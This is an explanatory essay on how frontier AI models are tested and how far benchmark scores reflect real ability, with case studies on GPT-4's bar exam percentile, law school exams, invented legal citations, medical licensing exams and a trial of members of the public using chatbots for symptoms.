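# Assessing the real capabilities of frontier AI models

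## How an AI model is tested and what a score means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People disagree sharply about what these models can do. Developers announce high test scores with each release, and critics reply that the tests are poor or that the scores do not predict how well the models do real work. Much of the evidence on either side comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the stored one.

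A benchmark score is evidence about a capability, meaning what a model can do under suitable conditions and not only what it did in one test. A model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once, but right when it can write out the steps, has the capability to multiply. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly the way height can. Testers infer the ability from scores, which raises the old question of how well performance reflects competence. Several tests of the same ability should at least agree with one another. Epoch AI, a research group that runs and collects benchmarks, reports in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) that scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects. The group combines these scores into a single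 capability index.

Any one score depends on decisions by several people. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, is a good example because it is simple and Epoch AI has published how it runs the test.

### The tasks

A benchmark's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability its makers claim it measures, and it depends on the tasks they choose. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Because AIME bars calculators, its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score does not predict how well it handles large numbers.

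A score also depends on the format of the questions and the accuracy of the answer key. GPQA Diamond offers four answers to each question, so a model that guesses blindly will get about 25%. An error in the key means that a correct answer loses a point and an incorrect one may gain it. Such flaws can cause weak models to rank above better ones, according to *Squashing fantastic bugs*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

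Publishing a test's questions risks contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. A model trained on a web page that contains a GSM8K problem and its solution can repeat the solution without doing the arithmetic. Contamination raises scores, and it can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train their models on huge quantities of internet text. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, which probably means that some models had been trained on the originals. Test makers can keep questions private, but this makes the results harder for others to check.

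### The harness

The developer or outside group running the test supplies the harness. This software gives the model its prompts, tools and memory and sets the number of attempts. In a programming test, for example, the harness might let the model open files, run code and read error messages.

For GPQA Diamond, the harness is little more than a template that presents the question with its four options and asks for a letter, but testers use different templates. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists four public implementations with four different wordings and with default temperatures (the setting that governs how random a model's output is) ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, that difference was not statistically significant, and repeated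 runs of a single implementation varied about as much.

The harness matters far more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness moved the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. Testers can compare models by giving them all the same plain harness, but to find out the most a model can do, they have to use the leading commercial products, which makes the comparison less clean.

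Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to get a model's best performance. A tester who gives the model the right tools, plenty of room for its answer and well-tried instructions elicits more than one who pastes in the question and takes the first reply. Weak elicitation lowers scores, sometimes for mundane technical reasons. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second model plays the user. Some companies that host open models cut long answers short or return errors, which a careless tester will count as wrong answers. Such faults affect outsiders more than developers, who know their own models, so a low independent score does not by itself prove that the developer exaggerated. The test environment can also raise a score. An agent with web access may find the answers online, so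 testers have to keep a growing list of sites to block.

### Attempts and grading

The tester also decides how many attempts the model gets. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results, which makes the score less variable without raising or lowering it. Other rules do raise the score. Under pass@k, a model gets credit for a task if any one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its expected score on that problem is 30% with one attempt. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Under majority voting, the harness collects many answers and submits the most common one, which helps on questions where the model is right more often than it makes any particular mistake.

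According to *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a post on a personal blog, labs may report scores on the same test using different values of k, the number of attempts a model gets at each problem, which means the scores are not directly comparable. Whether a high k is fair depends on how the model will be used. A programmer who can check code automatically loses little by discarding four bad attempts, but a person asking for advice usually cannot tell which of five answers is right.

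Benchmark makers write the scoring rule, and the tester turns it into code. On GPQA Diamond, a program searches the reply for the letter of the answer in a set format. A strict program lowers scores. Epoch AI found that three older open models scored between 13% and 15%, well below blind guessing, because they did not put their answers in the required format. Those scores measure how well the models followed the format and hardly reflect their knowledge of science. Programming tests run the model's code against a set of checks. Longer written answers need a human grader or a second language model, and the choice of grading model can change the score considerably.

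### The reported score

Finally, whoever publishes the results chooses which ones to report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that press releases and company blog posts have replaced peer-reviewed papers as the main place where developers compare their models, and that developers select which benchmarks to highlight there. By the paper's count, 11 major developers highlighted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025. With so many to choose from, a developer can easily leave out a test on which a new model did badly.

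The published score may also differ from what outsiders measure. In October 2024 Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for its new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in settings but could not say which ones, because those who publish scores often omit the prompt and the temperature. Epoch later compared developers' published scores for eight models with its own runs and found no statistically significant differences. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported 85.7% and Epoch measured 84.5%. This is reassuring, but the check was lenient, because Epoch's standard errors were about 2 to 3 points and only a gap of roughly 4 to 6 points would have counted as significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's.

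Developers often report a human score beside the model's. A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. If 40 accountants with five years' experience average 70% on a bookkeeping test, then 70% is the baseline for accountants of that kind, not for the best accountants or the public. A weak comparison group makes the model look more capable. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes human baselines as often unavailable or inconsistently measured, and Bean and colleagues found that only 32.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed included a comparison with a human baseline.

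### The standard error of a score

Chance plays a part in every score as well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given the model a somewhat different score, and the standard error estimates how different. For a test with n questions, each marked right or wrong, on which a model gets a proportion p right, the formula is:

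SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 94% on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.94 × 0.06/198), or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is about 3.3 points here. The model's true success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 90.7% to 97.3%.

Suppose a rival scores 96%. Its two-point lead amounts to four questions on this test. The rival's standard error is about 1.4 points, and the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.7² + 1.4²), or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval for the lead is 2 ± 4.3 points, or −2.3 to 6.3, so the rival could be the weaker model. When both models have answered the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question, which gives a more precise estimate because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.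 If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead falls to about 1.6 points, but the interval still includes zero. Without that method, a test would need more than 900 questions for a two-point lead at this level to be significant.

Repeating the test averages out the model's own inconsistency, but the 198 questions stay the same. In an example that Miller works through, even endless repetition removes only two thirds of the variance. The simple formula can also understate the error when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, because those questions are not independent. On the reading test DROP, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. No standard error covers contamination, a faulty answer key or a test that measures the wrong thing, and adding more questions of the same kind will not remove those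 errors.

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. If the five best models all score between 93% and 96% on GPQA Diamond, their order is mostly noise. Akhtar and colleagues applied a standard-error test to the top five models on each of 60 benchmarks and judged nearly half of the benchmarks saturated. That share depends a good deal on how they counted questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions counted as one of 100, which widens the margin of error. When they used the full number instead, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although most moved only to a neighbouring band and the order of the benchmarks changed little.

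People who build and run tests describe the same trend. A speaker on Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimated that most benchmarks last months, and the very good ones a year or two. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, thinks the field has a much clearer method for raising scores than for creating meaningful tests at the frontier.

### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

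Bean and colleagues examined how much attention benchmark makers pay to construct validity. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, nearly all the relevant ones from 2020 to 2024, and used a keyword search to narrow these to 2,189. A language model cut the set to 522, from which 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One reviewer then answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the ability its authors wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. A second reviewer repeated the work for 46 of the papers. The two reviewers' answers agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the percentages are better read as rough estimates than as exact counts.

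Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks rested on a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence that the test measured the intended ability. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This is the hardest of these shortcomings to excuse, because a basic standard error takes one line to compute.

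Bean and colleagues overstated their evidence when they wrote, on a web page about their review, that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". They recorded what benchmark authors had defined, tested and justified, and a benchmark without a written definition may still measure something useful. Their sample also ends in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in frontier models.

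### Hardt's defence of a flawed instrument

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts nearly all the criticism of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he believes they are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". His book *Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) expands an argument he had already summarised in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should keep their test questions secret, but machine learning researchers published theirs and competed on them for years. This should have produced models that fitted the quirks of the test and little else, yet ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, guided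 the advances in image recognition of the 2010s.

Part of Koyejo's explanation in *Compass and certificate* is that the ranking of models is more stable than their scores. He cites the clearest evidence, a 2019 experiment in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed. The old test was therefore still a mostly reliable way to pick the better of two models, although its exact percentages were badly wrong as a guide to accuracy on new images.

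Hardt does not think that this stability carries over safely to language models. Nobody outside the developer knows what a model saw in training, and a worse model may score higher simply because it was trained more heavily for the test. He proposes training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Another problem is that adding a few weak models to a ranking that combines many tasks can change the order of the leaders.

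Koyejo accepts that benchmarks can guide developers but denies that this makes them able to certify a model as fit for use. A developer choosing between two versions of a model needs to know only which is better, and a wrong choice wastes a training run. A regulator deciding whether to allow a system needs the absolute level of the score to be meaningful in the setting where people will use the system. If it isn't, the consequences fall on people who had no part in the test.

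## GPT-4 and the bar exam

Most American states require lawyers to pass a bar exam, so a pass certifies that someone is fit to practise. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The next day Illinois Tech, the university of one of the researchers who ran the test, repeated the claim in a press release. *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the 10th. The claim that GPT-4 passed has held up well, but the percentile was inflated because it compared GPT-4 with an unusually weak group of candidates.

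### How GPT-4 got 297 points

The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the Uniform Bar Exam, which takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Of these, 200 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as contracts and evidence, 120 from six half-hour essays, and 80 from two 90-minute performance tests. In each performance test, candidates use a case file and a small library of legal sources to write a document such as a memo. States set their own pass marks, between 260 and 273, and generally require no minimum on any one part, so strong multiple-choice answers can make up for weak essays.

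For the multiple-choice part of the test in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) bought an official full-length practice exam. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly, which converts to 157 points, while human test takers averaged 68%. It did best in contracts (88%) and worst in civil procedure (61%), and beat the average student in five of the seven subjects. OpenAI looked for the test questions in the training data and found none, but it was checking its own model.

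The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time because this produced more detailed answers, whereas a human candidate gets the whole question at once. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a practising attorney, read the answers and agreed on marks out of six. They judged them against "representative good answers", which are written by real candidates and published by state bars. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the performance tests. That is 70% of the marks, so it received 84 of the 120 points for the essays and 56 of the 80 for the performance tests. The total was 157 + 84 + 56 = 297, one point below the 298 that OpenAI reported.

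The marking is the weakest part of this work. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) compares it with the official procedure, in which trained NCBE graders use a detailed point sheet for each question. Before they start, they mark 30 anonymous practice essays to make sure they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues had no formal rubric (a list of marking criteria), and their two markers knew they were reading a model's answers. Nobody knows what marks the "good" answers had received. Katz and colleagues also sent blinded samples to other lawyers, who gave the same marks or higher, but apparently without a rubric either. GPT-4's results on other writing tests are a further reason for doubt. OpenAI placed it between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on a school exam in English literature and around the 54th on the writing part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants.

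### One score and four percentiles

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on both the score and the group. The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the Uniform Bar Exam. OpenAI's technical report gave no source for its figure, and the draft paper by Katz and colleagues mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. The percentile came from a chart that Illinois had published for its February 2019 exam, which was similar to the uniform one. A score of 300 was at the 90th percentile on that chart. Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, calculated the percentile of GPT-4's score of 298 in other groups.

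| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

February candidates score lower because most of them failed in July and are retaking the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. In February 2023, 35% of the state's repeat takers passed, compared with 62% of first-time takers. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. GPT-4 was therefore 34 points above the February median but only 16 above the July one. The ABA Journal headline *Repeat test takers drag down bar pass rates for February exam* shows that the pattern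 persists.

The July group also includes people who have failed before, about 23% of candidates nationally. To leave them out, Martínez had to estimate the scores of first-time takers, because nobody publishes them. He assumed that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. NCBE figures gave him a mean of 287.6. He calculated the standard deviation, which describes how widely the scores spread, from the pass mark and pass rate in New York. If x is the pass mark, μ the mean and z the number of standard deviations between them, then:

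σ = (x − μ)/z

His percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. That would put GPT-4's score of 298 about 0.30 standard deviations above the mean of 287.6, higher than 62% of scores in a normal distribution.

Among first-time takers who passed, GPT-4 scored at about the 45th percentile. The most common pass mark, 270, is half a standard deviation below the mean, so about 31% of first-time takers fail. Of every 100 first-time takers, 62 scored below GPT-4, including the 31 who failed. That leaves 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives the widely repeated figure of the 48th percentile, but in his own table that corresponds to a score of 300.

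The 15th percentile for written work is the roughest of these estimates. Martínez assumed that everyone with a written score below 135, half the pass mark, had failed, and removed them. Candidates with strong multiple-choice answers can pass with less, and he acknowledges that the assumption is implausible. Including those candidates would probably raise GPT-4's percentile a little, but it would still be far below the middle of the group.

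### The researchers' reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile when Reuters asked them about Martínez's paper for *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called the figure conservative, saying it left out GPT-4's high essay scores and relied on results from before the pandemic, which they suspected had harmed students' learning. Neither reason justifies choosing February. The footnote in their draft applied the percentile to the combined score, which includes the essays, and Martínez's July chart for Illinois also predates the pandemic. Their stronger point was that their paper was mainly about the total score, which the published version compares with the pass marks.

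Martínez largely agrees that GPT-4 passed. He repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times with several settings, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He also accepts that the essay marks would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to turn the pass into a fail. With 158 points from multiple choice, GPT-4 needed 112 of the remaining 200 to reach 270, and by his estimates fewer than one in twenty first-time takers do that badly on the written parts. But if the true written score was nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July takers on the written half of the exam.

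Martínez also measured how much the prompt matters. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when simply asked to answer them, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples and a set format. That improvement raised it from the 70th percentile to the 95th among July takers on this part of the exam. The better prompt changed GPT-4's standing about as much as switching the comparison from February to July takers changed its overall rank.

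### Law exams since GPT-4

Newer models do much better on the same kind of question. In March 2026 the legal software company Descrybe tested ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro on 200 multiple-choice questions from the bar exam. According to its press release, *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on Legal Reasoning* (2026), each model missed between 13 and 23 questions, or got roughly 89% to 93% right. Descrybe was launching a competing product and had no reason to overstate their scores, but some of the questions may have been in the models' training data.

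Written answers have improved too. Law professors at the University of Maryland gave OpenAI's models their final exams and graded the answers on the same curve as their students'. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, would have received grades from B+ down to D. In spring 2025 the reasoning model o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B, as TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports. The professors had not yet arranged fully blind grading, so some of the doubts about GPT-4's essays also apply here.

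A year later GPT-5.5 received two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+. In an abstract posted as TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), the professors suggested that progress on law exams might be levelling off, but allowed that the result could be noise. Eight exams are too few to settle this, and a model that already gets A+s has little room to improve. Other legal tests have the same problem. On LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the top three models scored between 88.3% and 88.6% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026). Such a narrow range could mean that the models have stopped improving at law, or only that the test is saturated.

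Results from other countries also suggest that models are stronger on multiple choice than in writing. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian legal exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the average top human score on all four multiple-choice exams. But when five graders compared its written papers on procedure, ethics and leading cases with a human's, all five gave the human the higher total, by 9 to 50 marks. The model did about as well as the human on ethics, and most of the marks it lost were on the other two papers. In Taiwan, five models reached the score needed to pass the bar exam and three of them came close to the average successful candidate's score, according to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), but other language models marked the essays.

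### Does a model take the exam "open-book"?

Human candidates cannot bring books into the bar exam. Martínez argues that GPT-4 can in effect take it "open-book", because its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) hold so much of the text it was trained on. If so, its score overstates its ability relative to that of people, who have to learn the law in a few years and remember it under pressure.

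The exam offers a partial test of whether GPT-4 relied on recall. The performance tests include all the law candidates need, and the instructions warn them not to rely on what they remember of similar cases. If GPT-4's results depended mainly on recall, it should have done worse on these tests than on the essays. Katz and colleagues expected the performance tests to be harder for it, but it averaged 4.2 out of six on both the performance tests and the essays, and it largely avoided bringing in outside law. The evidence is thin, because there were only two performance tests and the same two people marked everything.

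A model's stored knowledge is less like a book than an exceptionally large memory, with gaps that the model may not notice. On the Maryland exams, one of o3's lowest grades was in administrative law. Its training data did not include *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a central precedent in the subject. Someone with an up-to-date book could have looked it up. When the professors gave o3 70,000 words of class notes to use in another exam, it did slightly worse, though they tried this only once.

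The open-book argument is therefore a fair objection to the percentile, which ranks GPT-4 against people who had to work from memory. It does not show that GPT-4 lacked the capability, since a client has no reason to care whether a correct answer came from reasoning or from training on an enormous amount of text.

### What examiners take for granted

A more serious objection is that the exam tests only part of what a lawyer needs. The typical American candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education. Examiners can assume that such a person knows whether they have read a case, can keep track of a client's affairs for months and will ask for help when a problem is beyond them. In people, these abilities tend to come with the legal knowledge that the exam tests. A model may have the knowledge without these abilities, in which case the same score is weaker evidence of fitness to practise.

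Martínez adds that the questions cover general law, not the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. He also points out that candidates gain nothing from exceeding the pass mark, so a high percentile is less informative than it would be on an exam where people compete for the highest scores.

Critics could use an objection this broad to dismiss any exam result. It becomes testable when they name an ability they say the model lacks and someone measures it. Controlled trials of legal work and court records of invented citations both provide relevant evidence.

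*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal work. Law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4, and the results were graded blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved the quality of their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. Where it did help, the weakest students gained the most. This fits Martínez's corrected figures, which put GPT-4's written work a little below average among first-time takers, since an assistant at that level would be expected to help weak students most. With the written part compared against first-time takers, the exam was a better guide to legal work than critics might conclude from the headline 90th-percentile score, which implied a more useful assistant.

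Later models raised quality as well as speed. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal tool that searches for sources and bases its answers on them. The researchers randomly assigned each student to complete two tasks with each tool and two with neither. Students produced better work with AI on four of the six tasks, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). Productivity rose significantly on five, by between 50% and 130%. Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts and sources in the students' work. Two law firms helped pay for the study, and the makers of both tools provided free access.

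Another trial, with about 100 students, found a limit to these gains. Students who used AI to synthesise legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better than those who worked without it, and they also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. When all the students then used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved but some strong ones got worse, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. In all three trials, a person with legal training worked with the model on a well-defined task. The trials are good evidence that the ability measured by the exam carries over to supervised legal work, but they did not test how a model would do alone.

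### Invented citations

Examiners can safely assume that a human candidate can tell whether a case exists. In 2023, a few months after GPT-4's launch, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with such material. It contained 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The legal software company Vaquill AI (2026) put the total at 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 American decisions.

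Some of these errors are serious. In 2026 New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, as The Jerusalem Post reported in *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites, found that even leading legal research tools that retrieve real documents before answering gave answers with invented or false content 17% to 33% of the time. So the critics were right that a model could pass the bar exam and still lack something every competent lawyer has.

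However, the database is a poor guide to how often current models make this mistake. A case enters it only when somebody files a document containing the error and a court notices. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed, and in one listed case, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, the court later accepted an audit that traced the errors to a person. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined a sample of 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they came overwhelmingly from solo practitioners and small firms.

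Use of the tools has also grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students with summer jobs at firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. With more people using AI, the number of decisions could rise even if the models' error rate fell. Estimating that rate would require a random sample of filings written with AI, including those in which nobody found a mistake.

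## Medical licensing exams and the care of patients

Doctors, like lawyers, must pass an exam before they can practise, and developers were testing language models on medical licensing questions before GPT-4 came out. The value of these scores is easier to judge in medicine than in law, because researchers have also compared models with doctors on real hospital cases and run trials that followed patients after they left the clinic. Models have done very well on the exams and the hospital cases, but the people who use them have gained much less.

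### Exam scores

The usual test is MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, on which about 60% counts as a pass. Google's Med-PaLM, a language model adapted for medicine, passed that mark at the end of 2022. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at 58%, GPT-4 Turbo at 82%, GPT-4o at 88% and o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released in December 2024, at 96.5%. Scores rose similarly on exams elsewhere. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide*, which pooled published results, put GPT-3.5 at 56.3% and GPT-4 at 82.7%. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* found that four leading models from 2025 scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on the Japanese national exam, with no significant difference between any two. MedQA stopped separating the best models at about the time of o1.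 In April 2026 o1 still ranked first, and the top twelve models were within 1.1 points of one another, while a gap had to be about 1.2 points to be significant on the 2,000 questions Vals AI used. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

### Questions with the right answer removed

A model could score 96% because it knows medicine or because it has learned what right answers tend to look like. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations. They took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". One question, described by PsyPost, was about a newborn with an inward-turning foot, a problem that usually goes away without treatment. The correct answer had been "Reassurance", so in the altered version a model had to reject the other three original options. A clinician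 checked the altered questions, and the researchers kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models, told to reason step by step, answered both versions.

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
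| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. On that view, the drops in score show how much the models relied on familiar answer patterns. Three of the six models fell below the usual pass mark, which suggests that their grasp of the material was not secure.

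However, the altered questions are also harder. A candidate can answer the original by finding the best of four options, but the altered version requires certainty that each of the other three is wrong. A question about the most appropriate next step often includes options that would be reasonable but not ideal. Doctors would probably lose marks too, but the study included none, so the results don't separate the effect of pattern matching from that of the added difficulty. The sample was also small, which leaves the size of each drop uncertain. The 95% interval is 28 to 51 points for GPT-4o and 3 to 19 for DeepSeek-R1.

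The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least, but later models still had large drops when Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *ReMedQA*, made the same change to questions from MedQA and two other collections. GPT-5-mini fell from roughly 90% to 64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89% to 55%, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 87% to 64%. None of these was its developer's strongest model, and to save money the researchers let GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash do only a little reasoning.

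Faulty questions may also explain part of these drops. In the earlier experiment, the clinician ruled out 32 of the 100 altered questions. If a similar share of the *ReMedQA* questions had the same fault, even a perfect model would have lost up to 32 points, about as much as these three did. The repeat therefore doesn't show how far newer models share the weakness.

Other changes to the tests give clearer evidence that models can answer correctly without reasoning about the medicine. When Cocchieri and colleagues hid the question and showed only the four options, the same three models typically got 40% to 50% right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A Microsoft Research paper, *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), reports that GPT-5 and other leading models often answered questions about medical images correctly even after the testers removed the images.

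Memorised questions seem to matter less. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models in September 2026, including small ones a hospital could run on its own computers. Each model saw only the answer options and had to reconstruct the question. The strongest models managed this for about one question in four, which suggests they had seen those questions in training. But their accuracy held up on the questions they could not reconstruct.

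The same researchers also withheld the options and asked for a written answer, and the average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. But many exam questions make little sense without their options. When Cocchieri and colleagues first rewrote the questions to stand alone and discarded those that couldn't be rewritten that way, their three large models lost only four or five points. In both experiments, another language model marked the answers.

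A model that scores well on a medical exam can also give false references, a fault that has caused lawyers much trouble. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 beat the average senior trainee on an orthopaedics exam, but that a third of the references it gave were invented or misrepresented.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

An exam question puts all the relevant facts into one paragraph. Examiners can do this because they assume a medical graduate knows how to get those facts from a patient. But a person at home who feels ill has to decide what to tell a chatbot without knowing which symptoms matter.

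Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people using LLMs could identify possible medical conditions and decide what to do about them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant read one or two scenarios as if they were the patient, decided what to do and named the conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

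| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Listed by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. The four groups did about equally well at deciding what to do next, and 43% of all responses were correct. The models could help less with this decision, since on their own they chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases.

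The table shows that, on average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. The participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

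At least another 34 points were lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. They left the person to choose among them, whereas a doctor would have asked further questions to rule some out. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is hardly better than chance.

Tests without real users would have missed the problem. Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. The researchers also had a second language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and did well on different scenarios.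 Developers who test medical chatbots on simulated patients may therefore greatly overestimate how well the chatbots work for real people.

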